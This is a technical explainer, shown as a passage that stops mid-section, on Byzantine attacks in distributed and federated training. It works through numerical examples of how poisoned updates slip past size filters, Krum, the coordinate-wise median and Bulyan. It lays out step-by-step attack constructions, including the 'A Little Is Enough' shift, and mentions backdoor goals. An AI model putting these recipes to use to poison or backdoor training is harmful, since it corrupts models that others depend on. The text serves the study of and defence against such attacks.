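# Byzantine attacks that stay within the normal size of honest updates, and why size filters miss them

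## How many computers train one model, and what a size filter checks

Engineers often train a machine-learning model on many computers at once. One of them, the server, keeps the current version of the model. The others, the workers, each calculate how the model should change, and the server combines their results to update it. They repeat this process, often for thousands of rounds. The server cannot check a worker's result without redoing the work, so a worker that has broken down, or that an attacker controls, can send false results. Computer scientists call such a worker Byzantine, a term they have used since the 1980s for a machine that may fail in any way.

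The simplest attacks send very large false results, which a server can stop by discarding or shrinking anything too large. Other attacks keep every false result about as large as an honest one, so a size limit lets them through. Since the late 2010s, researchers have studied how much harm these attacks can do and what else might catch them.

### One round of training

A model is a long list of d numbers, called its parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's errors. The gradient is a list of d numbers that gives, for each parameter, how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases. Moving every parameter a little way against its gradient lowers the loss. Computing the exact gradient over all the data takes too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent estimates it at each step from a batch, a small random sample of examples.

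Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe the usual way to spread the method over a server and n workers. In round t the server sends the current parameters x_t to every worker. Each worker draws a batch, computes its estimate of the gradient and sends it back. That vector is the worker's update, u_i. The server feeds all n updates into a formula F, the aggregation rule, and changes the model:

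x_{t+1} = x_t − γ · F(u_1, …, u_n)

Here γ is the learning rate, a small number that sets how far the model moves. F is usually the plain average, but Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single Byzantine worker who knows the other updates can make the average equal any vector it chooses.

In a data centre, one operator owns all the data and machines, so it can distribute the examples at random, and any worker can read any part of the dataset. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning" for a method that trains on phones while the photos and typed messages stay on them. Each phone uploads only an update computed from its own data. To reduce communication, a phone usually takes many small training steps before it reports, so its update is the total change it made to the parameters.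 The server adds the average change to the model, whereas it would subtract an average gradient, but this difference in sign is only a convention.

Federated systems also differ in scale. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical phone deployment as having between a million and ten billion devices. In each round, the server samples 50 to 5,000 devices from those that are idle, charging and on wi-fi. The survey also describes systems of 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, where the same members can take part in every round. An attacker with one phone may get only one chance to send a false update, while an attacker inside one hospital could send one every round.

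### Why honest updates differ

Even in a data centre, honest workers never send identical updates, because each draws a different batch and so its estimate of the true gradient has a different random error. Blanchard and colleagues model honest updates as scattered around the true gradient and correct on average. The scatter is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many examples.

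Federated learning adds a second cause, heterogeneous data. McMahan and colleagues point out that the data on a phone reflects how its owner uses it and will not represent all users. A larger batch doesn't help, because the phone's entire dataset is skewed. For example, *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, each with their own style and roughly a hundred images. An honest worker whose owner writes an unusual 7 will push the model in a different direction from the others. This makes attackers harder to spot, and the survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) still lists honest minority updates that look anomalous among the main weaknesses of robust aggregation.

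### Length, spread and direction

Three quantities do most of the work in this subject, and a model with only two parameters is enough to show them.

The norm of an update is its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The update (3, 4) has norm √(9 + 16) = 5. The same formula works in any number of dimensions, so (1, 2, 2) has norm 3.

The spread, σ, is the standard deviation of the honest updates in one coordinate. Suppose four honest workers send (2, 3), (2, 5), (4, 3) and (4, 5). The mean of these updates, μ, is (3, 4). Every value lies 1 away from the mean in its coordinate, so σ is 1 in both coordinates.

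The inner product of two vectors measures how much they agree in direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, so for (4, 3) and (3, 4) it is 12 + 12 = 24. A positive result means the vectors point broadly the same way, zero means they are at right angles, and a negative result means they point in broadly opposite directions.

Now add a fifth worker, a Byzantine one, that sends the exact reverse of the honest mean.

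| Worker | Update | Norm | Inner product with μ = (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | (2, 3) | 3.6 | 18 |
| Honest B | (2, 5) | 5.4 | 26 |
| Honest C | (4, 3) | 5.0 | 24 |
| Honest D | (4, 5) | 6.4 | 32 |
| Byzantine E | (−3, −4) | 5.0 | −25 |

By length, E is the most ordinary worker in the group. Its inner product gives it away.

For a small step size γ, the loss falls by about γ times the inner product of the true gradient and the vector the server applies. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) argue in *Fall of Empires* that this inner product must not be negative, or the loss can be expected to rise. They were criticizing earlier guarantees, which only bounded the distance between the aggregate and the true gradient. When the true gradient is short, as it is late in training, a vector can be close to it and still point the wrong way.

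In the example, the four honest workers' updates average (3, 4). Including E changes the average to (1.8, 2.4), which points in the same direction but has length 3 instead of 5. With one reversed worker in five, the only effect on this round is that the step is two fifths shorter.

### What a Byzantine worker knows and wants

Formally, a Byzantine worker may send any vector. The cause need not be malicious. Blanchard and colleagues mention stalled processes and biased data samples, and *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) adds numerical errors and faulty communication. An attacker can also get the same effect without taking over the machine, by altering its messages on the way to the server. Byzantine workers may collude. If f of the n workers are Byzantine, their share is δ = f/n. Most defences assume that δ is below one half, because above that the attackers are the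 majority.

Papers differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. Blanchard and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the attacker knows the aggregation rule and every honest update. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does the same, following the reasoning in cryptography that a scheme that withstands an all-knowing opponent will also withstand a weaker one. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) objects that an attacker who can read honest workers' data or gradients has breached their privacy before the attack begins. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) considers that much access impractical in deployed federated systems and gives the attacker only the data on the devices it controls. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for networks without a central server, likewise limits the attacker to its own clients' data, their aggregation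 rules and whatever it can observe locally.

The weaker attacker, which sees only its own data, can still work out what an ordinary update looks like, at least in a data centre. If the operator has distributed the data at random, the attacker's workers hold a fair sample of it, and Baruch and colleagues observed that a handful of workers is enough to estimate both μ and σ. Heterogeneous data makes the estimate worse, though the attacker still receives the current model whenever the server selects one of its devices.

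Attackers broadly aim either to lower the model's accuracy in general, which is called an untargeted attack, or to make it misbehave only on inputs they have chosen, which is called a backdoor. A standard example of a backdoor is an image classifier that labels green cars as birds and gets everything else right. Sun and colleagues also imagine a phone keyboard that suggests a particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is".

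Researchers disagree about which aim deserves more worry. Baruch and colleagues think untargeted damage is not very interesting, since the attacker gains nothing lasting from it and the server will notice that training has failed. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that a small loss is easy to miss. If a model could have reached 85 per cent accuracy but stops somewhere between 78 and 82, its owner has no way to know that 85 was possible, and a competitor benefits from the gap. The second argument seems stronger for attacks that stay within the normal range, because the attacker might settle for a modest, unexplained shortfall.

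### Two kinds of size filter

A size filter is any rule that judges an update by its norm alone. It needs a threshold, M. One kind discards every update longer than M. The other kind, norm clipping, shrinks a long update until its norm equals M and leaves shorter ones as they are:

clipped u = u · min(1, M / ‖u‖)

where ‖u‖ is the norm of u. Clipping scales all coordinates by the same factor, so the direction survives intact. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) distinguishes this from clipping by value, which cuts off each coordinate separately and can bend the update.

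The two kinds of filter behave differently against a careless attacker. Let worker E send (−30, −40), with norm 50, and set M at 8. Without a filter, the average becomes (−3.6, −4.8) and the model moves backwards. Discarding E's update restores the average to (3, 4). Clipping reduces E's update to (−4.8, −6.4), and the average becomes (1.44, 1.92), which points the right way but is shorter than (3, 4). Sun and colleagues point out that this difference disappears against an attacker who knows M, because that attacker never sends an update longer than M and the discarding filter discards nothing.

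How well this works depends on where the server sets the threshold. The simplest choice is a fixed number that all workers share. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), which presents a framework for banks and hospitals, uses a fixed threshold. Clipping there limits the effect of a single false update. It also bounds the influence of any one client, and the system needs that bound to add the right amount of noise for privacy.

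Honest updates usually get shorter as the model converges, so a fixed threshold that fits the early rounds later lets an attacker send updates that are increasingly large compared with honest ones. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) therefore sets the threshold at 1.5 times the median norm of the current round's updates. Without the multiplier, half of the updates would exceed the threshold, and most of those would be honest. On a digit-recognition task, the resulting bound ranged from 0.24 to 0.86, so no fixed value could have matched it throughout.

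These filters use the median because a single outlier can shift the mean by any amount. With E's norm at 50, the five norms in the example have a mean of 14.1 and a median of 5.4. A threshold of 1.5 times the median is about 8, while 1.5 times the mean would admit updates with norms up to 21, about four times the honest average. As long as most workers are honest, the median norm stays within the range of honest norms, though attackers can still shift it within that range. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) uses the same reasoning to set its bound at the median itself.

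Whatever the value of M, the filter uses only the norm of each update. The vectors (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have norm 5, so the filter must treat them alike. A median-based threshold uses the other workers' updates, but only their norms. To detect that E points away from the others, the server would have to compare whole vectors, as Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean do in different ways.

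A size filter also ignores the direction of a worker's past updates. If worker E has pushed the model the same way for fifty rounds, the filter treats its update in round fifty-one like its first. Even the filter in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, which sets its threshold from all earlier updates, uses only their norms. Keeping a record of each worker's updates is hard when the workers are phones, because in the systems that Avent and colleagues describe, the server cannot address a particular device, and each device will probably take part only once.

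Some gap of this sort is unavoidable. Fenaux and colleagues argue that any defence that removes outliers or limits their influence, and still lets the model learn, must let through updates that are close enough to the honest ones. Their argument does not establish how much an attacker can do with this gap.

Suppose a Byzantine worker keeps every update below the threshold, so the server accepts each one without scaling it down. How much damage can that worker do?

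## 2016–2018: Very large gradients, the first defences, and the room left in many dimensions

A worker that ignores the threshold altogether can wreck a plain average, but it can do almost nothing to a filtered one. Suppose 50 workers train a model and, to keep the sums short, every honest worker computes the same gradient g. Forty-nine workers send g, and the Byzantine worker sends −1000g. The average is

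(49g − 1000g) / 50 = −19.02g

so the model takes a step 19 times too long in exactly the wrong direction. This is the large-gradient attack.

If the attacker sends −kg instead, the average is (49 − k)/50 times g. The model stops moving at k = 49 and moves backwards at normal speed at k = 99. A lone attacker has to send an update about fifty times as long as anyone else's before training even stalls, and a longer one to do more harm. The server can catch this without a finely tuned threshold. If M is ten times the honest length, a discarding filter removes −1000g, while a clipping filter shrinks it to −10g and leaves the average at 0.78g. With M at 1.5 times the honest length, the clipped average is 0.95g, so the attack shortens the step by one twentieth.

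Early experiments relied on attacks with very large gradients. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) trained a digit classifier with 20 workers, six of which sent random numbers with a standard deviation of 200 in every coordinate. In a model with 100,000 parameters, such an update has a length of about 63,000. Averaging failed, but every robust rule they tested kept the model learning, with Krum among the slowest. Any size filter would also have removed those six updates, so the test can't distinguish a good rule from a crude one.

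The calculation above favours the filter because it assumes a single attacker and no noise in honest updates. Without these assumptions, an update's length is no longer a reliable measure of the harm it does.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

The first defences compared the updates with one another instead of checking each against a limit. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two that treat each parameter separately. For each parameter, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the n values that the workers sent. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values, a share β at each end, and averages the rest. If fewer than half the workers are Byzantine, each median lies between two honest values, however extreme the false ones are. The trimmed mean has the same protection when β is at least δ.

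Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, looks at whole vectors. The natural idea is to choose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two colluders can beat it. One sends an enormous update, which drags the average of all the updates to some remote point. The other sends exactly that point, which then has the smallest total. Krum avoids this by counting only near neighbours:

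1. For each update, find the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours. The sum is the update's score.
3. Output the update with the lowest score.

Only one worker's update then changes the model. MultiKrum, a variant that practitioners tend to prefer, averages the m updates with the lowest scores.

A more thorough method would check every possible group of n − f updates and average the most tightly packed one. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, called this rule Brute and worked out its running time. With 57 workers, 27 of them Byzantine, a server that checked a billion groups a second would need more than five months for one round.

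The earlier five-worker example shows how the rules that need less computation behave. The honest updates are (2, 3), (2, 5), (4, 3) and (4, 5), and worker E sends (−30, −40). Sorted, the first coordinates are −30, 2, 2, 4, 4 and the second are −40, 3, 3, 5, 5, so the coordinate-wise median is (2, 3). The trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest value of each coordinate and averages the rest, which gives (2.67, 3.67). Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its nearest neighbours, here two, and picks the lowest score. Every honest update scores 8 and E's scores 5,878. The server breaks the tie in favour of the first worker, so the output is again (2, 3).

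These rules also handle the attack that defeated the size filter. If E sends (−3, −4), which has the ordinary length of 5, the median and the trimmed mean don't change, and E's Krum score is 172, compared with 8 for the others. All three rules assume that honest updates form a clump around the true gradient and that a harmful update has to leave the clump. Blanchard and colleagues described their approach as a way "to preclude the vectors that are too far away". But Yin and colleagues warned that Byzantine values of only moderate size are hard to detect and can still do significant damage, even when few workers send them.

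In the five-worker example, a reversed update lies well outside the cluster of honest updates. The honest updates differ from their mean by only about 1.4, while the mean has length 5.

### Fifty workers and a million parameters

Now take a model with d = 1,000,000 parameters. Let the mean of the honest updates, μ, have length 0.1, and let each honest update carry independent random noise with standard deviation σ = 0.001 in every coordinate. A noise of 0.001 looks negligible beside 0.1, but there are a million coordinates of it. The squared length of the noise is about d·σ² = 1, so its length, σ√d, is also 1. It is almost exactly at right angles to μ, and the length of an honest update is therefore

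√(0.1² + 1²) ≈ 1.005

Nearly all of an honest update is noise, so it points about 84 degrees away from μ, and any two honest updates are within a degree of being at right angles to each other. They share only a small common part, which becomes visible when the server averages many of them. Their lengths differ by only about a tenth of one per cent, because random variations in a million coordinates largely cancel. The server can therefore estimate the normal length very precisely.

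Let 12 of the 50 workers be Byzantine, so δ = 0.24, and let each send a vector of length 1.005 pointing exactly opposite to μ. Along the direction of μ, the average is

0.76 × 0.1 − 0.24 × 1.005 = −0.165

Without the attack, the average would be +0.1. With it, for a small learning rate, the loss rises about 1.65 times as fast as it would have fallen. All 50 updates have the same length to three digits, so a filter with M at 1.5 times the median norm lets them all through. Attackers who raised their updates to that limit would push the average to −0.29.

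In general, let L be the longest update that the filter permits, and let a share δ of the workers send updates of length L against μ. The average points backwards along μ when

δ·L > (1 − δ)·‖μ‖

which is the same as δ > ‖μ‖ / (‖μ‖ + L). With L = 1.005 and ‖μ‖ = 0.1, the share has to exceed 9.05 per cent, so five workers out of 50 are enough and four are not.

If μ and σ stay the same and only the number of parameters changes, the requirement falls quickly:

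| Parameters, d | Length of the noise, σ√d | Length of an honest update | Byzantine workers needed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1005 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.141 | 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1.005 | 5 |
| 100,000,000 | 10 | 10.0 | 1 |

In real models, μ and σ change as the model grows, so the table illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict how a particular network will behave. The attack depends on the ratio of the noise to the gradient. A server can lower that ratio by having workers use larger batches. A batch 100 times as large cuts the noise in the million-parameter example to 0.1, and the attackers then need 21 workers instead of five. But the gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so the ratio tends to rise late in training.

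Lowering the clipping threshold below the length of honest updates doesn't help, because it shrinks honest and malicious updates by the same factor. If the server clips every update to length 0.1, the length of μ, all updates shrink to a tenth of their length, and each honest update contributes only about 0.01 along μ. The average along μ is then −0.0164, a tenth of what it was and still in the wrong direction.

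The example assumes that the attackers know the exact direction of μ. If they know only the 38 honest updates, they can reverse the average of those instead. The noise in this average has length 0.16, more than the signal, so the average gives a poor estimate of μ's direction. The result along μ is then about −0.05, which is weaker but still in the wrong direction.

### The robust rules on the same numbers

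The median, the trimmed mean and Krum are meant to improve on a size filter, so they should be tested on the same 50 updates. Krum uses only the distances between updates. Two honest updates differ only in their noise, so the squared distance between them is 1 + 1 = 2.0. An attacker's update differs from an honest one by 0.1 + 1.005 = 1.105 along μ and by the honest worker's noise in the other directions, so the squared distance is 1.105² + 1 = 2.22. The attackers all send the same vector, so the distance between any two of their updates is 0.

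With n = 50 and f = 12, Krum counts 36 neighbours. An honest worker's nearest 36 are all honest, so its score is 36 × 2.0 = 72. An attacker's nearest 36 are the other 11 attackers, which add nothing to its score, and 25 honest workers, so its score is 25 × 2.22 ≈ 55. Krum picks the lowest score and therefore outputs an attacker's update. The model moves by −1.005 along μ, six times as far backwards as under the plain average.

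A check for identical updates would catch these 12, but the attackers can disguise them while giving up almost nothing. If each attacker adds its own random noise of length 0.1 and shortens the rest of its update to keep the total length at 1.005, its score is still about 56.

A single attacker can also beat Krum with an update shorter than any honest one. If it sends a noiseless vector of length 0.8 in the direction opposite to μ, its squared distance to each honest update is 0.9² + 1 = 1.81. The squared distance between two honest updates is 2.0, because both contain noise. When set for one Byzantine worker, Krum sums the squared distances from each update to its 47 nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest score. The attacker scores 85 and an honest worker about 94. This works because noisy updates in many dimensions leave the middle of their cloud empty, and a vector placed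 there is closer to every honest update than those updates are to one another.

In *Fall of Empires*, Xie and colleagues proved that Krum will select a small reversed copy of the honest mean if all the attackers send it, provided the honest workers are numerous enough and their updates are some minimum distance apart. A crash can cause the same failure without an attacker. Blanchard and colleagues had the server treat a missing update as a vector of zeros. In this example a zero vector is at squared distance 1.01 from every honest update, so if one worker crashes, Krum selects the zeros and the model stops moving.

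The median and the trimmed mean fail in a different way. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and μ is 0.0001 in every coordinate. The attackers' vector then has −0.001 in each coordinate, which is one σ below zero and ordinary among honest values that range over several σ. The attackers' twelve values shift the median down by about 0.4σ. That error is tiny for one parameter, but it has the same sign in all million parameters, so the errors add up to 0.4 along μ, four times the length of μ. The trimmed mean, which drops 12 values at each end, removes about seven of the attackers' values and five honest ones from the low side, and its error is similar.

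Each coordinate of the median still lies between honest values, as guaranteed. But when the noise is larger than the signal, those values lie on both sides of zero. Xie and colleagues give an example with honest values −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose mean is 0.1. Two attackers sending −4 and −2 make the median −0.1, which has the opposite sign.

| Rule | Movement along μ |
|---|---|
| Average, no attack | +0.10 |
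| Average, with or without a size filter at 1.5 times the median norm | −0.17 |
| MultiKrum, averaging the best 38 | −0.25 |
| Coordinate-wise median | −0.31 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping 12 at each end | −0.32 |
| Krum | −1.01 |

With these numbers, every robust rule does worse than the plain average. MultiKrum keeps all 12 attackers and discards 12 honest workers. The example is harsh, and the results for the median and the trimmed mean depend on μ being spread evenly. If all of μ were in one coordinate, an honest value there would be 100σ from zero, the attackers' −1.005 would be a clear outlier, and both rules would ignore it. Krum uses only distances, so how μ is spread doesn't affect it.

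None of this contradicts the proof that came with Krum. That proof requires n > 2f + 2 and also

η·√d·σ < ‖μ‖, where η² = 2·(n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2))

For 50 workers, 12 of them attackers, η is about 23.6, so the gradient would have to be about 23.6 times as long as the noise. In the example, the gradient is a tenth as long as the noise. To meet the condition with larger batches, each worker would need about 55,600 times as many examples per round. Even with one attacker among the 50, η is about 10.

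The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The five-worker example narrowly fails it, yet Krum worked well there. The proof shows why some such condition is needed: Krum can choose a Byzantine update only if it is roughly as close to the honest updates as they are to each other. When those distances come almost entirely from noise, an update that close can still point against the true gradient. Blanchard and colleagues wrote that where the gradient is short compared with the noise, Byzantine workers may use the noise to bias the server's choice. Their theorem therefore guarantees only that training reaches a region where the loss is almost flat.

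Later work has tightened the constants, but the noise remains in the formula. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust at all, nine years after its introduction. They measure a rule by a coefficient κ*, the largest possible value of

(squared distance from the rule's output to the honest average) / (average squared distance of honest updates from that average)

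and they show that κ* is at least f/(n − 2f) for every rule. With 50 workers and 12 attackers this is 0.46. Their bounds place MultiKrum between 1.8 and 5.5, and Krum between 1.7 and 8.5. The denominator in the million-parameter example is about 1, so for any rule whatever there is some arrangement of updates with this much spread in which the output misses the honest average by 0.68. The gradient is 0.1 long, so no guarantee in this form can promise even the right direction. These are worst cases, however, and the arrangements behind the Krum and MultiKrum lower bounds put the honest workers themselves in separate clusters. They are therefore more relevant to heterogeneous data than to workers who differ only by random noise.

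### What robust statistics had already found

Estimating an average from partly false data is an old problem in statistics, and statisticians met it before engineers did in distributed training. In 2016, a year before Krum, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues gave one of the first efficient algorithms that solve it in many dimensions. In the revised version of that work, *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2019), they explain why simpler methods fall short. If an adversary replaces a share ε of points that have noise of standard deviation 1 in each of d coordinates, the average can still be wrong by an amount of order ε√d after the statistician removes every obvious outlier.

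The survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) gives the reason in the same terms as the 50-worker example. Honest points lie at a distance of about √d from the true mean. The statistician can safely delete anything much farther out, but a stricter cut would delete honest points too. An adversary can therefore put all its points at distance √d in one direction, where they survive the cut and shift the average by ε√d. In the example's notation, this shift is δσ√d = 0.24, the amount the 12 attackers contributed.

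The obvious generalisations of the median have the same weakness. An estimator that is off by ε in each coordinate can be off by ε√d overall. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, can be wrong by as much when the false points are all displaced in the same direction. When the honest data is known only to have limited variance, *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) gives the unavoidable error of the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean as order σ√(δd), compared with σ√δ for the best possible method. In the example, these errors are 0.49 and 0.0005, and the gradient, at 0.1, falls between them.

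This is compatible with the proof by Yin and colleagues that their trimmed-mean method is essentially optimal for strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single minimum. If each worker holds N examples, no method can get the error below the order of (δ + 1/√n)/√N, and theirs attains it. But they leave out the number of parameters, d, when they summarise these rates, and they say that the dependence on d may not be the best possible. For a model with a million parameters, the omitted factor can be large enough to determine whether an attack succeeds.

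Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, measured the effect on artificial data. With 10 per cent of the points false, they raised the number of dimensions from 100 to 400 and the sample size in proportion, from 100,000 points to 400,000. The errors of the plain average, pruning distant points and the geometric median all grew with the dimension. The error of their own filter stayed almost equal to that of an average over the honest points alone.

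Their filter is based on the fact that the server doesn't have to find every false point. False points scattered in random directions may be impossible to tell from honest ones, but they largely cancel, so they do little harm. To shift the average far, the false points have to lie in a similar direction, which makes the data vary unusually much along it. In the 50-worker example, the attackers are about 1,100σ from the honest workers along μ, so they are easy to detect by checking that direction. Later defences search for such a shared direction.

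The √d gap overstates what a server could recover in practice, though. Diakonikolas and Kane's dimension-free guarantees assume on the order of d/ε² samples. With a million parameters and a quarter of the workers Byzantine, that is about 17 million updates, and the server has 50. Even if all 50 were honest, their average would have a random error of 0.14, which is larger than the gradient. Stochastic gradient descent tolerates this error because the error points in a new direction every round and mostly cancels over time, whereas the attackers always push against μ.

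### One false coordinate, and Bulyan

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, two of the inventors of Krum, soon attacked their own rule in work with Rouault. They observed that two vectors can be the same distance apart whether they differ slightly in every coordinate or enormously in one. Honest workers differ by about σ in each of d coordinates, which adds up to a distance of order σ√d. An attacker can stay within that distance while shifting a single parameter by order σ√d.

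Their attack computes the average of the honest updates, adds a number c to one coordinate, and has all the Byzantine workers send the result. The attacker chooses the largest c at which the aggregation rule still selects the vector. For Brute, this c is of order σ√d. For Krum it is larger still, because identical updates lower one another's scores. In the million-parameter example, Krum would accept a c of about 1.4 from the 12 attackers, which is 1,400 times the normal spread of that parameter. Limiting updates to the honest length of 1.005 would reduce c to just under 1.0, still almost 1,000 times the normal spread.

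El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that the attackers don't need to see the honest updates, because they can add c to a gradient of their own.

They tested the attack on two image tasks. The first was digit recognition, using a model with about 80,000 parameters and 27 Byzantine workers out of 57. They stopped the attack after 50 rounds, but the models trained with Krum and with a version of the geometric median had not recovered 950 rounds later. Brute, which they could run only with 11 workers, withstood the attack. The second task was recognising objects in small photographs, using a network with a million parameters and 18 Byzantine workers out of 39. After 1,000 rounds, Krum's accuracy was down by 33 per cent, and the geometric median had not produced a useful model.

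Those are nearly half of the workers. With nine Byzantine workers out of 39 on the digit task, the result depended on the learning rate. Both rules failed at a learning rate of 1, and at 0.2 both withstood the attack but learned more slowly than necessary. El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that one extreme coordinate, multiplied by a large learning rate, can move the parameters into a region that ordinary training never visits and has trouble leaving. They therefore consider a proof of convergence insufficient, because Krum may still converge, as its theorem says, to a model that doesn't work.

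Their remedy, Bulyan, adds a coordinate-by-coordinate check to an existing rule such as Krum:

1. Run Krum on all the updates, move the winner to a selected set, and repeat on the rest until the set holds n − 2f updates.
2. In each coordinate, find the median of the selected values.
3. Average the n − 4f selected values closest to that median, and use the result for that coordinate.

Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 workers to withstand f attackers, so 12 attackers require 51, one more than the example has. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that each coordinate of its result stays, on average, within a distance of order σ of any honest worker's value, so a push of 1,000σ in one coordinate can no longer get through. In their tests with nine Byzantine workers out of 39, Bulyan matched the accuracy of averaging only the honest workers' updates on both tasks. It lost some information when there was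 no attack because it averages so few values, but batches of 24 to 36 images made up for most of this loss.

The guarantee limits each of the million coordinates separately. An error of σ in every coordinate, always with the sign opposite to μ's, has a total length of σ√d = 1, ten times the length of the gradient. The 12 attackers who send −1.005 along μ already come close to this when μ is spread evenly, since each of their coordinates is about one σ from zero. If the example gains one honest worker, so that Bulyan can run, the Krum stage selects about ten of the 12 attackers among its 27 updates, because the attackers still have the lowest scores. They then make up more than a third of the values in the second stage, which moves the median in each coordinate down by about 0.8σ. The model moves by roughly −0.7 along μ.

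El Mhamdi and colleagues tested Bulyan against the single-coordinate attack, which it stops. A year later, Baruch and colleagues instead shifted every coordinate by a small amount, measured in standard deviations.

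## 2019: Attacks built from the honest workers' own spread

Honest workers' values for a single parameter differ by about σ, so a rule that rejected every deviation of that size would reject honest workers too. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that exploits this. The attackers estimate σ, work out how many multiples of it they can add without standing out, and add that amount to every parameter at once.

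### Choosing the size of the shift

The attackers aim for the median, because Bulyan and some versions of the trimmed mean average the values closest to it. Among 50 workers, 24 attackers fall just short of a majority. But suppose all 24 send the same value and two honest workers happen to have sent something higher. Then 26 of the 50 values are at or above the attackers' value, which becomes the median. The attackers therefore want the highest value that still has two honest workers beyond it. For each parameter they proceed as follows:

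1. Each of the f Byzantine workers first trains honestly on its own data. The attackers take the mean and standard deviation of these f results as estimates of μ and σ.
2. They count the honest workers they still need for a majority, s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f, where the brackets mean rounding down.
3. Assuming that honest values follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), they find the largest z at which about s honest workers will lie more than zσ above the mean.
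4. All f workers send μ + zσ. The curve is symmetric, so μ − zσ works equally well.

With n = 50 workers, of which f = 24 are attackers, the attackers need s = 2 honest workers above the line. The preprint by Baruch and colleagues puts the share of workers below the line at (50 − 2)/50 = 0.96, which corresponds to z = 1.75 in a table of the normal distribution. That fraction divides by all 50 workers, although only the 26 honest ones follow the normal distribution. Four per cent of 26 is about one worker, and the attackers need two. A reviewer of the conference submission counted only honest workers and wrote the fraction as (n − f − s)/(n − f), which gives 24/26 = 0.923 and a z of about 1.43. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula.

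Even at z = 1.43, the attackers don't set the median for every parameter. They do so when at least two of the 26 honest values lie beyond theirs, which happens for about 60 per cent of parameters, compared with 28 per cent at z = 1.75. For the rest, the median falls among the highest honest values, a little short of the attackers' value, so the attackers still shift it almost as far as they intended.

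The attackers would gain nothing by sending enormous values, because the median would still lie within the honest range and a rule that averages the values nearest the median would drop theirs. At a moderate z, their 24 identical values stay in the average and dominate it.

With only 12 attackers, the estimate of each parameter's standard deviation σ is typically off by a fifth, and the estimate of its mean μ by 0.29σ. Another NeurIPS reviewer complained that it was unclear whether the attackers in the experiments had used only their own data.

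### Is a shifted update really invisible?

Baruch and colleagues wrote that the attack "will go unnoticed no matter which defense the server decides to choose". The same reviewer replied that this holds only for the defences they examined and depends a great deal on z.

An honest update lies about σ√d from μ. The false update is off by exactly zσ in every coordinate, so it lies at zσ√d. With z below 1 it is closer to the mean than an honest worker, and with z above 1 it is farther away. The million-parameter example has σ = 0.001 and a mean of length 0.1. If μ is positive in half of the parameters and negative in the other half, the figures are:

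| Update | Length | Distance from μ | Distance from an honest update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.005 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| False, z = 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 1.04 |
| False, z = 1 | 1.005 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| False, z = 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.74 |
| False, z = 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 2.02 |

In this example, a size filter set at 1.5 times the median norm has a cutoff of 1.51, so it stops the attack with the preprint's z of 1.75 but passes the one with the corrected z of 1.43. A threshold on distance from the mean could do better, because the honest updates' distances are all within about 0.001 of 1.00, which makes 1.43 a clear outlier. Real honest updates are less regular, so the server would need a looser threshold.

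Xu and colleagues proved that for small z, the false update can look more normal than an honest one. They showed that its squared distance from the average is z² times the average squared distance of the honest updates, so whenever z is below 1, at least one honest update is farther out than the false one. Krum selects by distance, so it will tend to prefer the false update.

They also proved that the false update can have a higher cosine similarity with μ than some honest worker's update does. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the example, an honest update has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with μ, and the false update with z = 0.3 has 0.32. This advantage is not guaranteed. If μ were positive in every parameter and the attackers subtracted 0.3σ, their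 update would point exactly opposite to μ, with a cosine similarity of −1.

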